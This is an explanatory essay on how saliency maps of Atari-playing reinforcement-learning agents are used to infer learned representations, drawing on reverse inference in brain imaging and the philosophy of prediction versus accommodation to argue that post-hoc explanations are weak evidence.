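# Inferring what a network has learned from saliency maps, and why explanations built after seeing the map are weak evidence

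## What does a saliency map measure?

A saliency map is a picture that marks how much each part of an input affects a neural network's output, by some stated measure. It is usually a coloured overlay, bright where the effect is large and dark elsewhere. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, give the example of a network that recognises objects in photographs. A heatmap over a picture of a cat highlights the ears, and the viewer concludes that the ears matter most to the network's output of "cat".

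Researchers make saliency maps because a trained network consists of a very large collection of unlabelled numbers, which are hard to interpret directly. Many researchers go beyond identifying influential pixels and use the map, together with the system's behaviour, to infer what the network has learned, for instance that a game-playing program has learned to aim. It is hard to judge how strongly a map supports such a claim, or whether it matters that somebody thought of the claim only after seeing the map, without knowing what quantity the bright colours represent. That quantity differs between methods.

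### Networks, agents and representations

A neural network is a mathematical function built from layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies numbers from the layer below by adjustable weights, adds them up, and passes a result to the layer above. Training starts the weights at random values and adjusts them over many examples towards values that give better outputs. In a network that chooses between options, the last layer produces a raw score, called a logit, for each option. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

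An agent is a system trained by reward to choose actions. Most agents in this literature are networks that play old Atari video games. At each step the agent receives the screen image, selects a joystick action and collects any points the game awards. Its policy is the rule that maps the game's state to an action, or to a probability for each action. Many agents also estimate value, which is the total future reward, with later rewards counting for less. V(s) is the estimated value of state s, and Q(s, a) is the estimated value of taking action a in that state.

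In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) trained agents with a fairly typical architecture. Each agent takes an 80 by 80 pixel greyscale frame and passes it through four convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. A memory layer of 256 units then combines the result with information from earlier frames. The final layer outputs one logit for each action and a value estimate.

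A learned representation is information about the input that a network has learned to encode internally and uses to choose its output. In Breakout, for example, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall, some group of units in an agent might encode the ball's height. But a learned representation need not match a semantic concept, meaning something a human names in the scene, such as a ball, a tunnel or an enemy. Training rewards the agent for scoring points, which it can do using categories that no human player would recognise.

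### Four ways of making a map

One way to measure a pixel's importance uses calculus. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) starts with a simple case. Suppose the score for "cat" were a weighted sum of pixel brightnesses, say 3 times the first pixel plus 0.1 times the second. The weights would then be the importances, and the first pixel would count thirty times as much as the second. A deep network is not a weighted sum, but it behaves approximately like one for images very close to a given image, with the derivatives of the score with respect to each pixel as the weights. A pixel's saliency is the absolute value of its derivative (in a colour image, the largest absolute value among the colour channels), and a single backward pass through the network yields the whole map. The brightest pixels are those where a small change would affect the score most.

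Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applied the method to agents. Their network estimates the value of a state separately from the advantage of each action, which is Q(s, a) − V(s), so they could take derivatives of either. Such a collection of derivatives is called a Jacobian, hence the name "Jacobian saliency". In the driving game Enduro, the value map was bright along the horizon, where new cars appear, and on the score display. The advantage map was bright when a car was immediately in front. One network can therefore have quite different maps for the same frame, depending on which output the researcher picks.

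A derivative describes only the effect of very small changes. If a score rises with the brightness of the ball up to some level and then stays flat, the derivative at a fully bright ball is zero, even though deleting the ball would change the score a lot. Greydanus and colleagues objected instead that changing an image in the direction of the gradient tends to make it unrealistic.

The alternative is to make a definite change and record what happens. Zeiler and Fergus, in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), covered up portions of a photograph to find out which ones mattered to a classifier. A grey square, however, brings a new colour and new edges into the picture. It might, as Greydanus and colleagues put it, make a classifier more confident that it has been shown an elephant. They used a blur instead. For a location (i, j) in the current frame I, the altered frame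 is

I′ = (1 − M) × I + M × A

where the multiplication works pixel by pixel. A is a blurred copy of the frame. M is a mask that peaks at (i, j) and fades with distance along a bell curve, with a standard deviation of five pixels. The result is the original frame with one soft smudge in it. The idea is that a smudge over the ball in Pong makes the ball's position less certain and adds as little as possible that is new. They then ran the network on both versions and computed

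S(i, j) = ½ ‖z(I) − z(I′)‖²

where z is the list of logits and the double bars with the square mean "square each difference and add them up". For the value map they took half the squared change in the value estimate. They did this at every fifth pixel, which comes to 256 smudges for a frame of 80 by 80, and stretched the resulting grid back to full size.

This example uses invented numbers to show what the formula measures. A Pong agent has three actions (up, down and stay), and an experimenter blurs three patches of one frame, one at a time.

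| Blurred patch | Logits (up, down, stay) | Saliency | Probability of "up" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0, 0.5, 1.0 | – | 63% |
| Ball | 1.2, 0.9, 1.0 | 0.40 | 39% |
| Score display | 1.9, 0.5, 1.1 | 0.01 | 59% |
| Opponent's paddle | 2.5, 1.0, 1.5 | 0.375 | 63% |

Blurring the ball changes the logits by −0.8, +0.4 and 0. The squares of these changes sum to 0.80, and half of that is 0.40, so the patch over the ball is forty times as bright as the patch over the score display. "Up" remains the most probable action in every row, so a bright patch does not mean that the agent would have acted differently without it. In the last row, blurring the opponent's paddle raises all three logits by 0.5. The softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the policy does not change, even though the patch over the paddle is nearly as bright as the patch over the ball.

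Real positions show a similar effect. In *Explain Your Move*, Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019) examined a chess position in which the program Stockfish moves a bishop to trap Black's rook and queen. White's queen has no part in the tactic, but removing it changes the value of every move, so the formulas then in use marked it as salient. They also marked a black pawn whose removal improved a different move. The proposed remedy, SARFA, sets saliency at 2KΔp/(K + Δp). Here Δp is the drop in the chosen action's softmax share when the experimenter alters a feature, and K = 1/(1 + D), where D measures how far the other actions shift relative to one another. If the invented logits above were Q-values, this formula would give the ball about 0.38 and the opponent's paddle zero, with the same network and the same smudges as before.

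Researchers also choose what to put in place of the original pixels. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) compares four approaches that share one basic procedure, with alterations that include blurred circles, solid patches and randomly generated masks.

Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, removed whole objects. Their program slides a small stored picture of each object over the frame until it finds a match, then paints the object over with the background colour. The saliency of the object is

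w = Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a)

where s′ is the frame without the object and a is the action that the agent chose. This formula keeps the sign. If moving right in Ms. Pac-Man has a Q-value of 8 with a ghost on the screen and 11 without it, then w is −3, and the ghost counts as a "bad" object. A pellet that raises the expected reward gets a positive number. Maps of this kind are easier to read than a haze of pixels, because whole ghosts and pellets light up. Some of that clarity comes from the stored pictures, though, and people choose those. The map would show complete ghosts even if the network responded to nothing except their eyes.

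Attention maps need no alteration of the image at all, because the designers build the map into the agent. In the agent of Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, the first layers turn the frame into a grid of 27 by 20 cells. Each cell has a "key", a list of numbers used for matching, and a "value", a list of numbers to pass on (no relation to the value of a state). A later part of the network issues a "query" q. The weight of a cell depends on how well its key k fits the query:

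A(i, j) = exp(q · k(i, j)) / Σ exp(q · k)

with the sum running over all cells. If there were only three cells, with match scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights would be 67, 24 and 9 per cent. The network multiplies each cell's value by its weight, adds everything up, and hands the total to the layers that choose the action. Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues (2019), in *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents*, used a related module without the normalisation. To draw the map they shaded, for each unit, the region of the frame that can influence it, in proportion to its attention.

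An attention weight is a cell's share in a weighted average and doesn't measure the cell's effect on the output. A heavily weighted cell has almost no effect if its value is close to zero or if later layers don't use it. Convolutional and memory layers also compute each cell's contents, so one cell can carry information from neighbouring parts of the screen and from earlier frames. Mott and colleagues acknowledge that their maps "do not necessarily tell the whole story". They tested the dark regions in four games by setting every weight below a tenth of the maximum to zero, and the agent's performance did not degrade. This is decent evidence that the agents made little use of the dark regions in those games, but it doesn't show what they did with the bright ones.

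### Changed pixels and impossible frames

The gradient, the blur and the mask all concern changes to pixels. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) describes where those pixels sit in a causal chain. The game keeps a hidden state, which includes the positions of the ball and paddle, the remaining bricks and the score. A drawing routine turns that state into pixels, the network turns the pixels into logits, and the logits determine the action. Saliency methods intervene on the pixels and leave the hidden state alone, so a map measures only how much a given output moves when given pixels change in a given way in a given frame. Using a grey square instead of the blur, or the value instead of the policy, changes what is measured and may change the map.

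Blurring part of a Pong frame can create an image that would never appear in play, because the game never draws a half-dissolved ball or a smeared digit. Atrey and colleagues warn that the learned function may not be well defined for such images. The network will return logits for any 80 by 80 grid of numbers, but training fitted its weights only to frames that the game can draw. If blurring the ball changes the logits a lot, the cause may therefore be the loss of information about the ball or the strangeness of the smudge, and the saliency map would show the same bright patch in either case.

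Perturbation maps also cannot show when a decision depends on something being absent from the frame, as Mott and colleagues point out. Blurring a patch of uniform black leaves it unchanged, so I′ equals I and the saliency is exactly zero, even if the agent fires because that part of the screen is empty.

An intervention is a deliberate change to the input, the game or the network, made to observe its effect. Atrey and colleagues distinguish three kinds by whether the change affects the game state and the semantic concepts as well as the pixels.

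- A distortion changes the pixels and nothing else. Their example is adversarial noise, an alteration too slight for a person to notice that nevertheless changes a network's output. Most of the manipulations behind saliency maps, blurring included, are distortions.
- A semantics-preserving intervention changes the game state, and the pixels along with it, but keeps the concept under study. If an experimenter reflects the brick wall in Breakout from left to right, a tunnel through the wall is still a tunnel.
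- In a fat-hand intervention the experimenter sets out to change one thing and unintentionally changes others too. Teleporting the player's character to a new position also changes its distance from every enemy, so any reaction could be a reaction to either. The term comes from the literature on causal modelling.

The last two depend on which concepts are chosen. Reflecting the wall preserves "tunnel" but not "tunnel on the left", and an agent may have learned something closer to the second. Masking an object is a borderline case, because a maze with one ghost painted out may look like a frame the game could draw. Atrey and colleagues allow that object-based methods might produce any of the three kinds.

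### Which concept, and what use

Even a map without any of these faults would not show which concept the pixels stand for. Suppose the patch over the ball in Breakout is bright. Those pixels determine the ball's position, its distance from the paddle and the nearest brick, and, together with earlier frames, its direction of travel. A smudge degrades all of this information at once. As Atrey and colleagues note, many concepts can correspond to the same set of pixels, so the size of the reaction cannot be credited to one of them. The bright score display in Enduro has at least two possible readings, since the network could use the digits as a tally of points or as a kind of clock that shows how far the game has run. Most published claims about agents pick one such reading and use it to explain the agent's behaviour.

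The map also doesn't show how the network uses the pixels. In the invented Pong example, blurring the ball changed the logits from 2.0, 0.5 and 1.0 to 1.2, 0.9 and 1.0, which made "up" less likely. If the blur had changed them to 2.8, 0.1 and 1.0 instead, "up" would have become more likely, but the saliency would still have been 0.40. An agent that follows the ball and an agent that uses the ball's position as a cue for the next move in a memorised series could both have a bright patch at the ball.

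## How does an observer get from a map to a claim about what an agent has learned?

An observer who finds a bright patch over the ball in Breakout can normally also watch what the agent does with the paddle, and already knows what a ball is and what a competent player would do with one. Atrey and colleagues draw the inference as a diagram in which saliency, behaviour and semantic concepts all feed into a claim. The observer reasons backward from the saliency and the behaviour to a learned representation that would help cause both, and then proposes that the agent has it.

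The observer sees the map, the screen and the agent's moves, but not the network's representation or, usually, the game's internal state. The observer therefore has to pick out the "ball" and the "tunnel" by eye from the screen image. These concepts are the observer's own, and nothing in the procedure checks that the network divides up the screen the same way.

An observer needs two assumptions to get from a saliency map to a claim such as "the agent has learned to aim", and published claims seldom state either. The first is that a salient region corresponds to a learned concept, so if the ball's pixels are bright, something inside the network represents the ball. The second is that a relation between salient regions corresponds to a strategy, so if the ball and a gap in the wall are bright together, the agent is aiming the ball at the gap. Greydanus and colleagues needed only the first assumption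 to write that their Pong agent attended to little besides its own paddle. They needed both to say that the agent was positioning the paddle to return the ball at a specific angle.

Atrey and colleagues connect these assumptions with research on how people learn video games. People sort the objects on screen into kinds and work out which kinds affect which. This is a good way for a person to learn Breakout, but it isn't evidence that a network rewarded only for points learns the same way.

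### The submarine and the oxygen bar

In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine whose air supply steadily runs down. A bar at the bottom of the screen shows how much air is left, and the submarine has to surface for more before the bar is empty. Nikulin and colleagues report that one of their attention agents has learned to attend to this bar. They say that when the bar is nearly empty, attention concentrates around it and the submarine "reacts by rising to refill its air supply". They illustrate the claim with two frames but did not test it separately.

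Atrey and colleagues recommend writing such claims in three parts: a concept is salient, the agent has learned some representation, and a behaviour results. Here the concept is the oxygen bar and the behaviour is rising when the bar is short, and anyone can see both in the frames. The representation is the part that the observer adds. On the published reading, the network encodes how much air is left and sends the submarine up to get more. Several other representations would give the same map and the same ascent:

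- The network encodes only whether one small patch near the end of the bar has changed colour, and that change makes "up" more likely. Nothing in the network corresponds to an amount of air.
- The network uses the bar as a clock. Air runs down steadily, so the length of the bar also shows how long the submarine has been under water, and the ascent is one step in a routine that earned points in training.
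- The network uses the bar to estimate value. A nearly empty bar means that the points may be about to stop, which is useful for predicting reward even if the agent does nothing about it. The submarine rises for some other reason, such as a fish above it.
- The attention module gives the bar a large weight when it gets short, but later layers make no use of what the module passes on. Again the submarine rises for some other reason.

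This agent's design makes the simpler readings more credible. It sums its attention-weighted features over the whole screen before choosing an action, and Nikulin and colleagues suspect that this step loses information about where things are. Such a network might respond to the amount of some texture in the frame without representing anything much like a gauge.

The agents' scores also give some reason to doubt that the ascent in the two frames was a dependable habit. Agents of this type averaged 1,368 points in Seaquest, against 1,920 for a baseline without the attention module. An agent that reliably refilled its air could keep scoring as long as it avoided its enemies, and one close variant averaged about 10,000 points, though with an enormous spread. This is weak evidence because scores also depend on shooting.

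Nikulin and colleagues speculate that one of their Breakout agents has no high-level concept of digging a tunnel and "simply strikes wherever it has managed to strike already". They do not offer a similarly simple explanation for the submarine.

The later paper *Action Q-Transformer* (2023) repeats the oxygen claim with a different agent, which produces one attention map for its estimate of a state's value and separate maps for the advantage of each action. The value map is bright at the oxygen gauge only in frames where the air is running out, and the paper infers that the agent correctly recognises the need to replenish its oxygen. But even an agent that suffocated in every game would predict its reward better by using the gauge, because an empty gauge would mean the end of the game. The map is therefore decent evidence that the value estimate uses the gauge, but much weaker evidence that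 the agent recognises a need to surface.

Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal, whose claim Atrey and colleagues reprint, came to the opposite conclusion about another Seaquest agent. For each action, they generated screens that gave it a high estimated value. Low oxygen appeared on the screens for every action, even though "up" was the only sensible choice when oxygen was low, so they inferred that the agent had not learned the importance of resurfacing. They then let the agent play and found that it died mainly of suffocation.

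### Weighing one representation against its rivals

Bayes' theorem, the rule of probability for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows what an observer would have to know to choose between these readings. Let S be the observed saliency, B the observed behaviour and R the representation in the claim. Then

P(R | S, B) = P(S, B | R) P(R) / Σ [P(S, B | R′) P(R′)]

The left-hand side is the probability that the agent has R, given what the observer saw. P(R) is the prior, the probability that the agent has R as judged before the observer looked. P(S, B | R) is the probability of getting this map and this behaviour from an agent that has R. The sum runs over every candidate R′, including R itself.

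The numbers below are invented. In this example, the published reading has the highest prior and predicts the evidence as well as any rival.

| What the network has learned | Prior | Probability of the map and the ascent | Prior × probability | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of air left | 30% | 0.6 | 0.180 | 39% |
| Colour change in one patch of the bar | 20% | 0.6 | 0.120 | 26% |
| Bar as a clock | 20% | 0.6 | 0.120 | 26% |
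| Bar as a sign that points will stop; rises for another reason | 15% | 0.2 | 0.030 | 6% |
| Bar weighted but unused; rises for another reason | 15% | 0.1 | 0.015 | 3% |

The probability of the published reading rises from 30 to 39 per cent, entirely at the expense of the two readings on which the bar has nothing to do with the ascent. The published reading remains one and a half times as probable as the clock reading, as it was before the evidence, because both predict the evidence equally well.

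Now suppose the observer never thought of the clock or the colour change. The three remaining priors, rescaled to add up to 100 per cent, are 50, 25 and 25 per cent, and the same evidence raises the probability of the published reading to 80 per cent. The map, the ascent and their fit with the claim haven't changed, so the observer is more confident only because the list of rivals is shorter. In practice no list is complete, since a network may encode things people have no word for, and nobody can quantify how well a representation they haven't thought of would predict a map.

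It is tempting to treat the map and the behaviour as two witnesses who agree. The rules of probability allow a more careful account:

P(S, B | R) = P(B | R) × P(S | B, R)

Once the observer has seen the submarine rise, the map adds evidence only if the competing explanations that predict the ascent also predict different bright areas on the map. The explanations in the first three rows of the table predict nearly the same ones. If a network uses the bar's pixels to time the ascent, the bar will tend to be bright on the map during the ascent, whatever those pixels represent inside the network.

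More footage of the same kind would not help much either, because the air runs down in the same way on every dive. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats this as a problem of identifiability, which in statistics means whether the available observations could single out one answer. The paper argues that methods relating a network's inputs to its outputs are limited because several distinct explanations can account equally well for the same pattern. One example it gives is feature attribution, the family of methods that includes saliency maps. One remedy it suggests is to restrict which explanations are allowed. That can produce a definite answer, but the answer's reliability depends on whether the restriction was a good one.

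Choosing the priors is a separate difficulty. Someone who has played Seaquest will find the oxygen interpretation natural and may give it a prior well above 30 per cent. That preference reflects how people learn the game, and it is not clear that it should apply to a network.

### The same inference from brain scans

Neuroscientists have argued for two decades about an inference of this form. In an ordinary brain-imaging study, researchers give people a task that engages some mental process and record which brain areas become active. *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (Poldrack, 2006) described the opposite procedure, "reverse inference". Researchers find an area active, recall that earlier studies found it active when people were using process X, and conclude that the people in the new study were using X. In one of the paper's examples, an area called the striatum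 was active while people punished cheats in an economic game, and the researchers inferred that punishing cheats is rewarding. In another, the striatum was more active in rats suckling their pups than in rats given cocaine, and the researchers concluded that suckling was more rewarding.

As deductive logic, this is the fallacy of affirming the consequent: if X then Z; Z; therefore X. It would be valid only if the area were active only during X. Poldrack still saw some value in reverse inference. He wrote it in Bayes' form, substituting the mental process for R and the active area for the evidence, and argued that its strength depends above all on selectivity. If many processes activate an area, activity there is weak evidence for any one of them.

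Poldrack used a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons from 749 papers to estimate how selectively Broca's area responds to language. A 20 mm cube in that area was active in 166 of the 869 comparisons that concerned language (19 per cent) and in 199 of the 2,353 that did not (8.5 per cent), so activity there is about 2.3 times as probable with language as without it. An observer who initially thinks it 50 per cent likely that a task involves language should raise that to 69 per cent after seeing the activity, an increase that by a common convention counts as weak evidence. An observer who starts at 20 per cent would reach only about 36 per cent. Poldrack notes that the starting probability will generally be lower when the task does not directly manipulate the process being inferred, which is when people usually rely on reverse inference.

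To calculate a similar figure for the submarine, a researcher would need to know how often the bar is bright in agents that encode the amount of air and how often it is bright in agents that don't. That would require a collection of agents whose representations somebody had already established by other means. Poldrack at least had a database in which people had labelled each experiment by the kind of process it studied, though he thought even those labels were too coarse.

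He also found that smaller regions were more selective. With a 4 mm cube the factor rose from 2.3 to 4.5, and with a 40 mm cube it fell to 1.7. Sharpening a saliency map helps less. A sharper map can separate the bar from the sea floor, but even one that marked the bar to the exact pixel would leave the amount of air, the clock and the colour change as possible explanations.

The comparison with brain scans is loose in one respect, because a scan highlights part of the mechanism under study, whereas a saliency map highlights part of the picture on the screen, such as the oxygen bar. The map shows where information entered the network, but not where or in what form the network stores it. However, a map made by altering pixels records the effect of an intervention, while an ordinary brain scan only records activity during a task.

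Poldrack suggests that evidence from behaviour can strengthen a reverse inference, and observers of agents use it in much the same way. He cites work by Greene and colleagues, who inferred from brain activity that emotion plays a part in some moral judgements. They also found that people took longer to approve of harmful acts, such as pushing a person off a bridge to save several others, and interpreted the delay as a sign of emotional conflict. Poldrack accepts the delay as support to the extent that this reading is plausible, but adds that inferences from behaviour to mental processes have the same weakness as inferences from brain activity. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, a critique of this research, also argues that activity in the scanned areas was a very weak test of the theory, because those areas take part in many different processes. An ambiguous scan and an ambiguous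 delay can support each other only if they are ambiguous in different ways. The same is true of a saliency map and an agent's ascent.

Hutzler later defended a limited form of the inference, pointing out that a brain area may indicate a process quite reliably within one task even if it does so poorly across all tasks. Poldrack (2013), in *Is reverse inference a fallacy?*, did not dispute the analysis but replied that researchers rarely use reverse inference within a single task, and mostly use it where they don't know what to expect. He added that he had never called it wholly fallacious. For game-playing agents, Hutzler's point would support an inference from a new agent's map if the researcher had already trained many Seaquest agents and established which of them encoded oxygen. Both published oxygen claims concern new architectures, which have no such record.

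Machery proposed dropping the priors and asking only how much more probable the evidence is under one process than under another. In the invented table, the map and the ascent are six times as probable under the amount-of-air hypothesis as under the unused-bar hypothesis, and equally probable under the amount-of-air and clock hypotheses. This method avoids arguments about priors, but it can support a claim only relative to a rival that somebody has named.

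Calzavarini and Cevolani, in *Abductive Reasoning in Cognitive Neuroscience*, separate two uses of reverse inference. The weak use suggests which hypotheses are worth testing, and the strong use gives a reason to accept one of them as the best explanation available. But the best available explanation may still be a poor one if all the candidates are poor. Their main example is a 2015 paper by Lieberman and Eisenberger, who concluded from a large database that a region near the front of the brain, the dorsal anterior cingulate, is selective for pain. Yarkoni, who created the database, objected among other things that the conclusion rested largely on a comparison with just three other groups of terms. The 80 per cent in the Seaquest example likewise depended on a shortened list. Saying "The agent may be tracking its air" would be a weak and quite reasonable use of the map, while saying that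 it "has learned to attend to the oxygen bar, and reacts" is a strong use.

### How common the practice is

Atrey and colleagues surveyed how researchers use saliency maps of agents. They started with 90 papers that cited the works introducing Jacobian, perturbation, object or attention maps. Eleven of these papers made a total of 46 claims that used a map as evidence about an agent's behaviour.

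| | All maps | Jacobian | Perturbation | Attention | Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims found | 46 | 21 | 11 | 9 | 5 |
| Claims offering an explanation | 40 | 19 | 9 | 8 | 4 |
| Claims with further evidence | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

All 46 claims treat the salient area as what the agent is focusing on. Forty of them (87 per cent) also explain the behaviour by reasoning backward, sometimes with an explanation that came before the map and sometimes with one that came after. Only three claims (7 per cent) came with additional or more direct experimental evidence. Two of these involved changing what was on the screen to see how the agent responded.

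Some explanations attribute a lot to the agent. Yang and colleagues studied an Enduro agent that has to overtake a set number of cars each day. When only 13 cars remained, the bright area moved from the cars to the counter, and they wrote that the agent "celebrates in advance". They also report that the agent gets no reward between reaching the target and the start of the next day, so a counter close to zero predicts a stretch without points. The agent would need that information to estimate value, whether or not it was celebrating.

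Zahavy and colleagues wrote that a Seaquest agent had noticed a diver, misunderstood it as an enemy and shot at it. Atrey and colleagues object that it is unclear how anyone could disprove such a claim. A more specific claim might be testable, such as that the network responds to divers and enemies in the same way, but "misunderstood" need not mean that.

The survey supports the conclusion that researchers in this literature seldom checked such explanations, but its percentages need careful reading. Seventeen of the 46 claims come from Yang and colleagues and eight from Greydanus and colleagues, so two papers supply more than half. Atrey and colleagues also looked specifically for papers that used maps to explain behaviour, and they left out several mapping methods tied to particular models. The 87 per cent is therefore a share of the claims they collected, not an estimate of how often people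 who make saliency maps use them to explain behaviour. The survey also covers nothing after 2019 and little outside Atari. Atrey and colleagues describe every claim as an Atari claim, although one of the 11 papers is about car racing.

One team coded the claims and made a few mistakes. Atrey and colleagues cite a claim about the score display in Breakout as their example of an explanation stated in advance, but in their list they code it as offering no explanation. They file one of Nikulin and colleagues' Seaquest claims under Breakout. They also describe one of the three checks as collecting more saliency samples from further runs of the game, but the passage they quote, from Rupprecht and colleagues, is about how the agent died. Correcting such mistakes might change a count by one or two, which would still leave about nine in ten claims untested.

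## Does it matter whether the explanation came before the map or after it?

Atrey and colleagues classify the explanations in their survey as a priori if the researchers proposed them before seeing the map and then checked them against it, and as ad hoc if the researchers built them afterward to fit what they saw. People naturally trust a priori explanations more, because an explanation built to fit a map can hardly fail to match it. Philosophers of science have argued since the nineteenth century about whether this extra trust is justified, and some hold that when an explanation was proposed has no bearing on the evidence for it.

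### The score display and the dawn sky

The survey's a priori example is from Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016). *Graying the black box* studied a deep Q-network, an agent that uses a neural network to estimate Q(s, a) for each action. In Breakout, a player who clears the wall of bricks gets a second, identical wall. Each wall is worth 448 points, so the maximum is 896, yet the best agents of the time scored around 450. Zahavy and colleagues pointed out that only the displayed score distinguishes the second screen from the first. An agent that relied on the score digits might therefore fail to apply what it had learned on the first wall to the second. They presented maps from several games in which the score pixels affect the value estimate, to support their claim that the network bases its estimates on these pixels.

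*Learn to Interpret Atari Agents* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of an ad hoc explanation. Its Enduro agent learned to stop driving after meeting the day's quota of cars, when there is no reward until the next morning. But it started driving again shortly before the new day, even though the flags marking a completed quota were still up. Yang and colleagues found this intriguing and looked at the agent's "gaze", their name for a region to which the network assigns the highest importance. It was on some mountains and the sky, and they concluded that the agent recognises dawn from "the unique colours of the light gray sky and orange mountains" and sets off to get a head start.

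This explanation fits both the map and the behaviour, but the network cannot be responding to colour, because Yang and colleagues convert every frame to greyscale before the network receives it. At most, it could respond to the brightness of the sky and the mountains. Replacing "colours" with "brightness" would remove this error, but it would be another adjustment made after seeing the map.

Atrey and colleagues do not report how many of the 40 explanations in their survey came before the map and how many came after it. Counting them would be difficult because papers seldom make the order clear. Greydanus and colleagues wrote that after their Pong agent had played a winning shot, the map centred on the ball, and that this "makes sense" because neither paddle could still change the outcome. That sounds like an explanation found after looking at the map, but most of the claims present a map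 and an explanation together.

Even in the score example, the explanation may not have come before the map. Zahavy and colleagues built a tool that plots game states as points and shows the game image and its saliency map when the user clicks a point. They may have seen many bright score displays before they worked out the argument about the two screens. A paper presents its reasoning in the order that reads best, which may not be the order in which the researchers thought of it.

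### Known beforehand or used beforehand

*State of the field* (Douglas and Magnus, 2013) begins its review of the philosophical debate with three scientists. The first uses her theory to make a prediction, which a test confirms. The second collects some evidence and alters her theory to fit it. The third also fits her theory to evidence, but secretly, and then publicly predicts that the same evidence will turn up, which it does. The third scientist has clearly deceived people, but it is less clear that she has misled them about how good her evidence is. Predictivists think she has, because they hold that successful prediction generally supports a theory better than accommodation, which means fitting the theory to evidence already known. Accommodationists think that all three theories are equally well supported and that she lied about something incidental.

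Before taking sides, it helps to settle what counts as a prediction. Evidence has temporal novelty if nobody knew it when the hypothesis was constructed. It has use-novelty if nobody used it to construct the hypothesis, whether or not they knew it. Astronomers knew about a slow drift in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein's general theory of relativity accounted for it, so the drift was not temporally novel. The philosopher Elie Zahar argued that it was novel all the same, because Einstein had not used it to build the theory. (Earman and Glymour disputed his reading of the history.)

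A saliency map can also be use-novel without being temporally novel. This is true of Zahavy and colleagues' maps if they already had them but derived the score claim only from the rules of Breakout and the agents' results. Now consider a researcher who looks at a hundred maps from one agent, concludes that the agent tracks the score, and predicts that the score display will be bright on map 101. That map is temporally novel, and nobody used it to build the hypothesis, but it will probably look like the other hundred whatever the network is doing with the score.

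Under temporal novelty, if a colleague generated the map on Monday and the researcher thought of her explanation on Tuesday without having heard about the map, it would support her explanation less than if the colleague had waited until Wednesday. This consequence is awkward, so most participants in the debate now mean use-novelty when they speak of prediction. As Douglas and Magnus note, this makes predictions harder to identify. It is usually easy to establish a date but hard to establish what somebody relied on, and a person who knew a result may have tailored a theory to it without realising.

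Critics also object to the idea itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) quotes Jarrett Leplin, who doubts that a theorist's hopes, knowledge and intentions could matter so much to a theory's standing. Alan Musgrave proposed counting evidence as novel for a theory if the best rival theory does not also imply it, a test that does not depend on facts about the theorist.

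By Musgrave's standard, the score maps are fairly weak evidence even if the explanation came first. They may well show that the value estimate depends on the score pixels, but they are much weaker evidence for what interested Zahavy and colleagues, which was that the score might explain why agents fail on the second wall. Mott and colleagues found that their agents attended to the score in most games, and described it as an important factor in calculating value. An agent could use the score this way and fail on the second wall for some other reason. Zahavy and colleagues describe one possible reason. With only a few bricks left, the ball often settled into a fixed pattern of bounces that missed them all, which would also tend to hold an agent's total near 448. They suggested training an agent that never receives the score pixels, which would be a much better test than the maps.

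### Can data support a hypothesis that somebody built from them?

When nobody can tell whether a researcher predicted the evidence or accommodated it, Douglas and Magnus suggest presuming accommodation and giving the hypothesis whatever credit accommodation deserves. This works only if accommodation deserves some credit, and several philosophers have held that it deserves none.

Karl Popper, the best-known critic of ad hoc hypotheses, used the term more narrowly than Atrey and colleagues do. He called a hypothesis ad hoc if it was introduced to explain a particular difficulty and could not be tested independently. The dawn explanation is not ad hoc in this sense, because an experimenter could paint a dawn sky over frames from the middle of the night and, if the explanation is right, the agent should start to drive. The survey lists no such test, so the explanation is ad hoc in a looser sense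 that Zahar added later, which applies when none of a hypothesis's new consequences has been verified yet. A hypothesis built to fit a map stops being ad hoc in this looser sense once it passes such a test.

Popper objected that ad hoc reasoning is circular. In this case, the agent's recognition of dawn is supposed to explain why the sky is bright on the map, and the bright sky is the only reason to believe the agent recognizes dawn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Greg Bamford's reply, which seems right. An argument is circular if it offers p as evidence for q and q as evidence for p. Here the map is evidence for the recognition, but the recognition explains the map and isn't evidence for it, just as a wet street is evidence of rain and rain explains the wet street. Popper also objected that ad hoc hypotheses fail to make a theory more testable. Bamford disputes that too, and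 in any case the objection concerns what a hypothesis implies, not when somebody thought of it.

Ronald Giere gave a more direct argument that evidence never supports a hypothesis built to fit it. If the known facts were used to construct the hypothesis, he wrote, they "had no chance of refuting the hypothesis". Yang and colleagues chose an explanation that mentions the sky because the sky was bright, so the bright sky could not have refuted their explanation.

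Colin Howson replied that Giere had confused an experiment with its outcome. The content of a hypothesis is fixed, and a given fact either contradicts it or doesn't, however the hypothesis came about. Only the experiment can turn out either way. The map of the Enduro agent might have been dark over the sky, which would have counted against the claim that the agent uses the sky. Yang and colleagues would then have made a different claim, but that is a fact about them and doesn't change how the map bears on the original claim.

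Howson also gave a counterexample. An urn contains black and white tickets in unknown proportions. Somebody repeatedly draws a ticket, notes its colour and puts it back. Suppose that 620 of 1,000 draws are black (these numbers are invented). The natural hypothesis is that 62 per cent of the tickets are black, give or take 3 percentage points. This hypothesis comes straight from the data, and the data support it very well, because an interval calculated this way will contain the true proportion about 95 times in 100.

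Deborah Mayo gives an example in which sampling error is impossible. It uses the average score of a class on the SAT, an American college admissions test. If five students scored 1,000, 1,100, 1,200, 1,250 and 1,450, their average is 1,200. The hypothesis "the average score of these students is 1,200" comes entirely from the data, and the same data prove it.

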